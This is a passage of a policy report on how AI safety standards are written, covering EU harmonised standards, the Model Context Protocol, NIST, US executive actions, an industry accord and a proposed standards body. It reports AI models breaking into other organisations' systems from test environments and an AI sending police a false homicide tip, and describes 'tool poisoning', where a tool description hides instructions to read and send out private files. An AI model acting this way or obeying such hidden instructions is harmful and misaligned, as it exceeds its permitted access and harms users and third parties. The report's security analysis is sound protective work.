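| Drafting | Committee experts, with a vote by national bodies | Appointed chairs, with comments but no vote |
| Openness | Confidential working documents, then a public enquiry | Three public drafts |
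| Technical depth | Requirements that others should be able to check objectively | Detailed process for frontier risks, with limits set by developers |
| Legal force | Presumption of conformity after citation | A way to show compliance, without the presumption |

Procedure explains only part of the difference in speed. The code's safety chapter applies to a handful of companies, several of which had already written similar policies. JTC 21 had to write standards for products as different as medical devices and exam software, and its requirements had to be precise enough to pass the Commission's checklist. The code would probably fail that checklist because it lets each developer define its own acceptable risk.

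Drafting was more open for the code than for the harmonised standards. Anyone could compare the code's successive drafts, whereas JTC 21's agendas and minutes are not public, as the European Ombudsman noted in a letter to the Commission. CEN and CENELEC also restrict what participants may reveal about who said what. The Commission argued that drafts are not yet part of EU law and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Ombudsman evidently wanted more transparency, and on 27 November published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

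Standards have stronger safeguards at the end of the process than the code of practice did. In the public enquiry, people in member countries can comment even if they do not belong to a standards body, and the national standards bodies then vote. Participants in drafting the code could object to the last draft but could not block it.

### Speed against consensus

Critics can argue that both shortcuts sacrificed consensus for speed. The October 2025 measures moved six drafts from open working groups to a small team and allowed publication before the committee had dealt with the final comments. The code of practice departed further from consensus, because unelected experts decided its content and the companies it was meant to restrain had private access to those experts. Neither procedure fits the usual definition of consensus well.

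There is a strong argument that late standards protect nobody. A job applicant rejected by a biased system in early 2027 will not have the protection of the Act's high-risk rules, however carefully JTC 21 has debated its draft on bias. But lawmakers share the blame with the committee. The Act does not require companies to use harmonised standards, so lawmakers could have let the rules apply without them. They decided that the extra cost to companies would be too high.

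The loss of consensus also matters more for the standards than for the code. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers, so a mistake in the text can protect the company. A regulator who finds a code signatory's tests inadequate has no such presumption to overcome. Writing a code quickly with few formal safeguards therefore seems reasonable, but leaving known errors in a standard until the next edition seems risky. CEN and CENELEC could have kept the small drafting group and skipped the formal vote while still correcting serious errors found in the enquiry.

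### Whether standards will replace the code

The Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on the code until a harmonised standard covers the same obligations. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, although Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity.

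Developers might welcome a standard because it would give them legal certainty. But if the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the first standard again took 41 months, it would take effect in June 2030. The committee would also have to agree on tests and limits that the code leaves to each developer, and researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the risks.

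## Standards written by AI developers: agent protocols and a proposed self-regulatory body

AI developers also write standards themselves. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, they did so before any formal standards body. The best known of these standards is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting an AI application to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and its main competitors adopted it within months. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body to set safety standards for frontier models.

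### The Model Context Protocol

Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools, such as searching a calendar or sending a message, and describes each tool in text. The AI application passes these descriptions to its model, which chooses a tool to call. Connecting five AI applications to ten services could take 50 connectors without a common protocol. With a common protocol, each application and service needs to support it only once, for a total of 15 implementations.

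OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google DeepMind announced its support in April. They had little reason to refuse, since the protocol was free to use and every new MCP server made their products more useful. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google had moved Agent2Agent, its protocol for communication between agents, to the Linux Foundation in June 2025.

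Anyone can publicly propose a change to MCP. The proposal needs a sponsor among the project's maintainers, and the core maintainers decide whether to accept it. Someone must also build a working version before the change becomes final. Maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat, but the lead maintainers can veto any decision. The foundation's board controls the budget and leaves technical decisions to the maintainers, so transferring MCP to the foundation changed its ownership more than its technical decision-making.

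The process is open, but the veto is hard to reconcile with OMB's test of consensus, and there is no impartial appeals body. A federal agency could still use MCP as a widely adopted private standard. The Linux Foundation has turned its specifications into international standards before. SPDX, its format for listing software components, became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021 through PAS transposition, one of the shortcuts that ISO's new Adoption Process has replaced. MCP could also try to become an ISO standard, but it had four dated editions in its first 13 months, so an ISO edition would soon be out of date.

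### How security findings changed the protocol

The first edition of MCP had no common way for a remote server to check what a user had allowed. The March 2025 edition added one based on OAuth, a widely used system in which a service issues a token that lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password. Identity specialists objected that the design made each MCP server responsible for both issuing tokens and guarding the data.

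The June 2025 edition separated the two jobs. It also required applications to state which server a token is for, and servers to reject tokens meant for another. Suppose an employee connects an assistant to a weather service and to the company's files. A malicious weather service might try to use the token it receives to open the files, but the new rule requires the file server to refuse that token.

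The guidance published with the protocol also covers the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its own authority. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988.

Another weakness has been harder to fix. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. In its example, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained instructions for the model to read private files and send their contents along with the numbers, while the user saw only a calculator. The specification advises applications to get the user's consent before calling a tool and to distrust tool descriptions from unknown servers, but it acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these principles.

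Software can check whether a token names the right server, so the maintainers could turn that finding into a firm rule within three months. Deciding whether a sentence in a tool's description is an attack takes judgement, and the model that has to decide is the attacker's target. Findings about access control are therefore much easier to write into a protocol than findings about how models behave.

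### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, encourage open-source protocols, and research the security and identity of agents.

NIST had already issued two requests for comment that became part of this work. In January CAISI asked about threats specific to agents, how to measure their security, and how to limit what they can access, with responses due by 9 March. In February NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. The Center asked for comments by 2 April on how an organisation can identify an agent, give it only the permissions it needs, and record on whose behalf it acted. CAISI also planned listening sessions on obstacles to using agents in particular industries.

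These early documents gathered evidence and set no requirements. The concept paper proposed a practical demonstration using existing standards, and the candidates included MCP and OAuth. NIST's latest draft taxonomy of attacks covers many of the same problems.

NIST is not writing a competing protocol, which fits the government's preference for private standards. It can test MCP, publish the weaknesses it finds and suggest changes, but the maintainers can decline them. Proposing a change to MCP may still be a security researcher's quickest way to influence a specification that developers use, because it does not need a vote by national bodies.

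### The executive order of June 2026

Deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release is more contentious than agreeing on how systems connect, and the US government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models".

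Under the AI executive order, the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The model then goes first to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, point out that the order does not penalize companies for staying out, but they warn that those companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

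The order comes close to setting a standard, because it calls for a test and a threshold. However, the process is classified, so outside researchers cannot examine or repeat the test. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not count as covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The two-page text calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

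- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from accessing other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

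The clause on unintended access followed incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

The Accord creates no legal duties, but it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". "They're going to police themselves," he told reporters, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

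Like ISO/IEC 42001, the Accord describes who should check a company's controls but not what those controls must achieve. The developer that accepted one successful cyberattack in ten could satisfy all four layers and keep that limit. The Accord is firmer about outside auditors, but they would need criteria to audit against, and on these the companies agree only to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

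### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea of a separate body to write those standards is older than the Accord. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation that would test frontier models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokerage firms. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisation could also slow the industry if necessary. Within a week the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

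The government's version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the order, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the US technology publication The Information.

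OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. The provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
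- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments;
- certify independent auditors.

SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, but the working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members thought lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests. The first round was not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to their models later if those models became capable enough. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

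The Accord made the plan somewhat easier to defend politically. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicts that Clayton will give the six signatories "an implicit green light" for a self-regulatory organisation that would set safety specifications and incident-response standards.

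The government still makes some demands of the companies directly. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia, the task force declared that reporting security incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for companies (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Incident reporting is also a planned subject for SAFA, so its work could overlap with the task force's from the start.

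By early December 2026 there was a signed Accord and a government task force, but no sign that SAFA had opened or that it had published a charter, rules or standards.

### How the plan compares with a consensus body

OMB's five tests for a consensus body are a useful way to see what SAFA's founders would have to settle.

| Test | A consensus body such as SC 42 | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can join, usually through a national body | Three companies are planning it, with membership undecided |
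| Balance | No single interest may dominate | Frontier developers lead the planning |
| Due process | Published procedures, with time to review drafts | No published procedures |
| Appeals | An impartial process for complaints | None announced |
| Consensus | General agreement, with fair consideration of objections | No decision rule announced |

SAFA would not pass these tests in the form reported so far, though a good charter could change that. Nguyen suggests adding members from government laboratories, public-interest groups, and companies that deploy frontier AI in finance and health care. If SAFA rejected their advice, they could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer. That would improve openness and provide a kind of appeal. But if the new members could only advise, the founders would still dominate the decisions.

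Meeting the tests would have a practical benefit for the companies. Competitors that agree on common rules risk breaching antitrust law. A 2004 US law limits the damages a standards body can face if its procedures have the Circular's five attributes and it notifies the authorities of its work. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so the founders would still need to be careful. In its June 2026 policy proposal, OpenAI asked for legal certainty for developers that collaborate on safety.

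SAFA would start with less outside oversight than FINRA has, and might have less power over its members. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Nguyen notes that FINRA also has thousands of members, and that its board includes public-interest directors. SAFA would start with a few members and no government supervisor. Unless a law or contract required membership, a developer that disliked a test result could leave.

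### Speed and access against independence

A small group of developers can agree on a test far sooner than SC 42, whose specification on red-teaming is still unfinished. The developers also have access to their own unreleased models, and a standard for pre-release testing is of little use if the people writing it cannot try it on one.

Funding is another argument for a self-regulatory body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as writing that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing. CAISI's predecessor had too small a budget to pay for much testing of that kind.

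A private body might also be less exposed to political pressure. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The order to remove subjects from NIST's AI RMF shows that concern about political pressure is reasonable, although a body run by developers would answer to those developers.

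The main objection is that developers would be judging themselves. SAFA's founders could decide which models count as frontier models, what counts as an incident and who is qualified to audit them. Each choice could make a founder's product look safer without changing any test result. Nguyen expects the six Accord companies, if left alone, to measure only whether AI can develop itself, its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and how controllable and aligned it is. These measures are important but omit harms such as leaks of personal information.

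The head of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the large American AI developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A test that costs several million dollars might be a minor expense for Google but could keep a small company out of the market. If SAFA exempted small companies and open models to avoid this, it might miss a dangerous model. It would therefore need to base its threshold on capability, and small companies would need help with the cost of testing.

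Drawing on the history of financial regulation, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory bodies can do a narrow job but are no substitute for public oversight.

Speed and access are strong reasons to involve developers, but developers do not need to control the standards. CAISI already tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so outsiders can get access without giving developers that control. Developers could supply models, computing power and technical advice, while people with no stake in the release set the pass mark. SAFA could be most useful where the companies' interests conflict least with the public's, such as in creating a common format for incident reports.

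### Who would write the standards under the federal proposals

Three months before it confirmed the work on a private body, OpenAI had proposed giving the job to the government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Under the proposal, Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it to develop standards, evaluate models and certify private assessors. The assessors would periodically examine developers using CAISI's methods. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release.

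CAISI could recommend safeguards under this plan but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The plan also depends on tests that do not exist yet, including measures of loss of control and of AI's ability to improve itself. CAISI would develop some of these tests with the companies it would evaluate.

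Khan also questions the need for private assessors. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a new industry could. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and Khan's most urgent concern is that Congress could do this before CAISI's standards are ready, leaving neither system working.

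Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan describes it as a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests. The wording of a standard would matter much more under this plan, and developers would have more reason to fight over it, because a badly designed test could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

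Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, at about the same time as OpenAI's proposal. Earlier, in September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would bypass both CAISI and private bodies. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying their advanced systems unless they took part.

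*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would also have the government write the standards. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which looks optimistic given how long NIST took to produce its documentation draft.

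## How long each route takes, set against frontier AI

Committees have taken three to five years to write the consensus standards on AI whose dates are known. The gap between the underlying research and the first proposal for a standard was sometimes longer than that. The table compares the main cases, starting with the consensus documents.

| Text | First research result | First formal draft or proposal | Publication | First known use in law or certification |
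|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | No single result | August 2020 | December 2023 | 2024, in a Colorado law since replaced |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, proofs of robustness | 2013 | By July 2022 | August 2023 | None |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red-teaming | 2022 | April 2025 | Due December 2027 | None |
| EN 18286, quality management | No single result | May 2023 (request) | July 2026 | October 2026 |
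| NIST's documentation draft | 2018 | September 2025 (outline) | Not yet submitted to a standards body | None |
| NIST's AI RMF | No single result | December 2021 (concept paper) | January 2023 | 2024, in the same Colorado law |
| Generative AI Profile, on memorised data | 2022 | October 2023 (order to write it) | July 2024 | None |
| NIST's uplift guideline | By July 2024 | November 2026 | Open for comment | None |
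| EU code of practice, safety chapter | No single result | November 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| MCP's rule on access tokens | Spring 2025 | Spring 2025 | June 2025 | None |

### Where the time goes

The wait between research and proposal seems to be the longest part of the delay. Datasheets and model cards date from 2018, and after eight years nobody has formally proposed a standard based on them to SC 42. For red-teaming of language models, the wait was about three years, slightly longer than the 32 months the committee has planned for writing the specification. The delay for robustness is harder to divide into time before and after the proposal. SC 42 did not exist until 2017, so more than three years passed between the discovery that tiny changes can fool an image classifier and a proposal, and possibly many more.

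Some of this waiting is useful. A committee could not have written ISO/IEC 24029-2 in 2014, because Katz and colleagues' solver came out only in 2017. That reason does not justify the wait for documentation, because developers could use the 2018 formats immediately, and many did.

The next stage, drafting and voting, took a median of 44 months across four projects, with a range of 38 to 60. ISO/IEC 42001 took just under 40 months from approval to publication, and EN 18286 took 38 from the Commission's request to adoption. ISO/IEC 19795-10, the biometrics standard that US officials helped edit, took four years, and Part 2 of the AI testing series took five, according to ETRI. The sample is small, and only two of the projects belong to SC 42, but none finished within 36 months. The third part of the robustness series is unlikely to be much faster, because its enquiry vote closed shortly before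 June 2026, almost three years after the project began.

NIST and the EU's code of practice got through this stage much faster, in eight to 13 months, and the maintainers of MCP needed less than three. None of them had to hold a vote among countries.

The last stage, from publication to use, varies most in length. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption because a law already depended on it. ISO/IEC 24029-2 has been available for more than three years with no known use in law or certification, so some standards may never be used in either.

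ISO's new deadlines and Europe's shortened procedure both act on drafting and voting. Neither gives anyone a reason to propose a standard sooner.

### How far the frontier moves in 36 months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering. At that rate, the best score would rise by about 42 points during a 36-month project and about 51 during a 44-month one.

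The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and a ten-point gain is supposed to mean the same anywhere on it. A gain of 42 points is about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the index when Anthropic released it in June 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2, which shares the top of the index with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best score is now 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, so the exact gap is 43 points. Developers covered it in about 29 months, faster than the trend.

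The same page shows what the gap means on particular tests:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 54% | 97% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 18% | 93% |
| METR's time horizon | 11 minutes | 17 hours 25 minutes |

A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A committee that began a standard for testing AI in mid-2024, with a model in mind that could do a few minutes of such work unaided, would still be drafting it now.

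The 36-month allowance also covers more AI progress than it used to. In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024. When the Commission requested the EU's standards in May 2023, the leading model was GPT-4, which scores 122 in Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*. Scores shift as new results come in, and an earlier fit gave GPT-4 a score of 126. Measured from either score, the best score had risen by more than 40 points by the time EN 18286 took effect.

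Individual models lose their lead quickly. GPT-4 led for about a year, but the median lead since then has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. ISO's normal ballot on a new proposal takes 12 weeks. A committee that chose its test methods to suit the best model of the day could see another model take the lead before the vote closed.

The index is an imperfect measure of what standards have to cover, because developers can inflate scores by tuning their models to benchmarks, and strong results do not always carry over to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models on the institute's own tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. A committee writing standards for office assistants may therefore have more time than the index suggests.

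For cyberattacks it probably has less. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network in April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, since nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the two results came less than eight months apart. In August, SC 42's red-teaming specification still had no committee draft after 16 months as a registered project.

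### The case for leaving the frontier to others

Roberts and Ziosi asked whether formal standards bodies should try to keep up. They interviewed 50 people, including members of standards committees, staff of rival organisations such as industry consortia, and people in companies and governments who use standards. They wanted this range because committee members have an interest in their own institution's work. One interviewee suggested that some committee members see standards as the answer to every problem.

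The interviews focused on fairness in large language models. Researchers had studied bias in older AI systems for years, so the case shows what happens to a fairly mature subject when the technology changes. If a system only sorts job applicants into "interview" and "reject", a tester can compare the results for different groups. Developers can then rebalance the data, adjust the training or correct the outputs. A language model produces text, changes often, and is built into thousands of other products, so there may be no single decision to compare across groups.

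Interviewees saw four problems for the standards bodies: few companies adopt international AI standards, some groups take little part in writing them, technology moves faster than the committees, and the committees are used to settling technical questions, whereas fairness also involves values and national law. In the United States, for instance, a common rule of thumb flags possible discrimination if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's. If an employer interviews 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 76%, so the rule flags it. According to one interviewee, a standard built on this rule would be illegal to apply in Britain.

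Wider participation can also slow the process. Newcomers who could not attend every meeting reopened questions that the others had almost settled. One interviewee estimated that a new member needs more than 18 months, half the time ISO allows for a project, to become comfortable with the process.

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. The first was to let new organisations replace the old ones, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when ISO's own internet standards failed to catch on. They rejected this because internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, while AI companies have much weaker reasons to agree on rules that restrain them. The second was to use ISO's fast-track procedures more. They argued that these are still slow compared with AI development, and that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own text approved.

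They preferred a division of labour in which formal bodies would write higher-level standards for "trailing-edge" issues, meaning established problems with known good practice. These would especially be management standards that auditors can certify organisations against. Consortia and government AI institutes would handle "leading-edge" issues and supply the technical detail. For example, a standard might require a company to evaluate its model, and MLCommons might provide the benchmark. Unlike a shipping container standard, which a manufacturer can build from directly, an AI standard would need this additional technical detail.

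Their study is good evidence about how the committees work but weaker evidence about frontier safety. Countries disagree about fairness, but few would defend a chatbot that helps a stranger make a nerve agent, so conflicting values are a smaller problem for dangerous capabilities, though speed is a greater one. ISO has since abolished its 18- and 24-month tracks, which slightly strengthens their argument about speed.

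One of their premises is out of date. They saw little demand for standards that connect AI systems to each other, because companies' products did not need to work together. AI agents changed that, and the main developers were adopting MCP in the same year. Like the internet's standards, MCP came from outside ISO.

### The case for standardising early

The opposite worry is that if a committee waits for a subject to settle, developers will decide it themselves. David Collingridge described the general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): when a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to change.

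There are signs of this in AI. Several developers had published frontier safety frameworks before the EU's code of practice made them compulsory for signatories, and the code still lets developers set their own limits. Documentation may have followed a similar path. Product teams avoided the harder questions in datasheets, and NIST later made most of its fields optional, though it gives a different reason for doing so. MCP is a clearer case, because even thousands of words of good advice cannot easily change how agents read tool descriptions once every major developer has built products around the protocol.

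But early standards can preserve mistakes too. A documentation standard written in 2018 would have had no field for synthetic data or for training a model to refuse harmful requests. If a committee had based a pass mark for cyber capabilities on the UK institute's small network in April 2026, the mark would have been nearly useless for comparing the best models by December.

Roberts and Ziosi's division works well for test methods, where the science is unsettled and a hasty standard would probably be wrong. It works less well for duties that need no new science, such as reporting serious incidents, publishing the number of attempts in a test, or giving outside evaluators access to a model. Committees could write rules on these now. Companies might not accept the rules, but waiting is unlikely to make them more willing.

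The choice of partner also matters, because if a standards body leaves leading-edge issues to a consortium run by developers, the consortium's methods may become the established practice that the committee later standardises. Government institutes are a safer choice because they do not sell the models they test. Yet Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with the standards bodies appeared weak, while MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many company members, already had formal liaisons.

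### What survives the delay

SC 42's publications give some idea of what a slow process can produce. Of 41 documents described in iTeh Standards' catalogue, 22 are full standards, six are technical specifications and 13 are technical reports. The full standards mostly cover vocabulary, data quality, the stages of a system's life, and management. Work closer to safety research usually takes a lighter form, such as the technical specifications on explainability, on treating bias, and on controllability, which includes how control passes from one party to another. The formal methods standard for neural networks is an exception.

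None of the 41 descriptions mentions generative AI or language models. This omission matters little for management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, but more for standards that specify techniques. The specification on bias covers classification (sorting items into groups) and regression (predicting numbers). Its methods still work for those tasks, but a developer whose model writes job references will find little in it about the text the model produces.

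Numerical limits go out of date fastest. A benchmark separates models best when their scores are in the middle of its range. A pass mark of 60% on GPQA Diamond would have excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, but it would not distinguish between today's leading models. A limit tied to harm, such as a maximum risk of a successful attack, would stay meaningful for longer, but someone would have to keep updating the test that measures it.

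A drafter can check a proposed clause by asking whether it would still make sense for a model that scores 42 points better. A clause requiring testers to state how many attacks they tried would still make sense, but one requiring them to use a specific set of 500 attacks probably would not.

### Which remedies help

Lighter documents are the easiest remedy to try, but so far they have not been quick. Part 2 of the testing series, a technical specification, took longer than ISO/IEC 42001, a full standard. Skipping the worldwide enquiry saves a 12-week ballot and the work of answering its comments, which is not much in a project that lasts years. The main advantage of a lighter document is that members don't have to agree on everything first. For example, SC 42 could describe how to design an uplift study in a technical report without deciding how much uplift is too much.

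Dated versions suit material that changes often. MCP's maintainers published four in 13 months, and a developer can state which one a product follows. Consensus bodies would struggle to match that pace, since ISO's enquiry ballot alone takes 12 weeks and a final ballot usually follows it. If a European committee revised a harmonised standard every year, legal referencing would add to the wait, because the Commission would have to assess and cite each edition. Frequent versions therefore make most sense for a technical annex or benchmark that a faster institution maintains, while a slower standard sets out who must use it and what they must report.

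Pre-drafting is the only one of the three routes that can shorten the wait between research and proposal, but NIST's first attempt does not yet show that it will. The Zero Drafts project began 21 months ago, its documentation text has still not reached a committee, and the research was already seven years old at the start. Pre-drafting could save far more time if someone began within a year or two of a finding, once other researchers had replicated it.

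Few researchers have a reason to do that work, because a paper brings citations while a draft standard usually doesn't name its writers. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that standards bodies should credit academic contributions much as citations do, and recommend small, continuing grants for academics who take part. Both measures would cost little compared with testing a frontier model, and they address the stage where the cases lost the most time.

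## Who decides what becomes a standard

Several groups share control over which safety research becomes a standard. Companies have the most influence over drafting because they supply many of the experts and editors. National bodies vote on the draft, and public authorities decide whether the finished standard has legal force. Standards bodies publish little about who takes part, so estimates of industry's share of participants differ widely.

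### Six decisions

| Decision | SC 42 | EU standards for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which research to fund | Developers, governments and foundations | The same |
| Which topics to cover | Committee members | The European Commission |
| Which projects to propose | National bodies and some partner organisations | JTC 21, in response to the Commission's request |
| What the text says | Experts in a working group | Experts in a working group |
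| Whether to approve it | National bodies | National bodies |
| Whether to rely on it | Legislators, regulators and buyers | The Commission, by citing it |

Funders act first because a committee can only use research that somebody has paid for. For example, an industry group helped fund the biology trial with 153 novices. Developers can also study their own unreleased models, which most universities cannot do.

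In Europe, the Commission chooses the topics. It discusses a draft request with the standards bodies and other interested groups, and EU governments must approve the request (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023). The standards bodies can refuse a request but rarely do. SC 42 has no equivalent of the Commission and works on whatever its members propose.

ISO's rules have also allowed organisations with full liaison status to propose projects. MLCommons or the Partnership on AI could therefore propose a safety topic to SC 42 without first persuading a national body, though the committee's members would still have to accept it. A committee may be too busy for new work. In November 2025 ETUC reported a pause on new proposals while JTC 21 dealt with its late drafts.

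The working group's editor turns the discussion into text, and the convenor, who leads the group, judges when it has reached consensus. After the enquiry ballot, the experts have to answer countries' comments, which often conflict. They can look for a compromise, reject a comment or leave out the disputed passage. Pouget and colleagues warn that the standard may then not cover everything the Commission asked for. The group could drop a safety requirement this way even if no country voted against it.

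The final ballot is a less precise tool because it covers the whole text. A country that wants one stricter test has to decide whether that test is worth rejecting the rest of the standard.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The best-known count comes from *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group found 143 people who appeared to take part in JTC 21, the European committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. The group also looked at three national committees that publish their membership lists.

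| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

Corporate Europe Observatory looked for JTC 21's members by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added some whom others had named. It could not confirm every membership. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the count missed over a quarter of them. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be between 39% and 68%, depending on who the missing people were. The method might overcount consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, though the group saw no reason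 to expect a bias.

The European Commission cites a survey that found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. The committee's task group on inclusiveness sent the questionnaire to members in March 2025. The full results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check the response rate or the definitions. Two months before the survey, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

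Consultants may explain much of the difference. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classed the 24 consultants on its list as independents, companies would have made up only 38% of it. Whether industry has a majority therefore depends partly on who the consultants work for, and they do not have to declare their clients.

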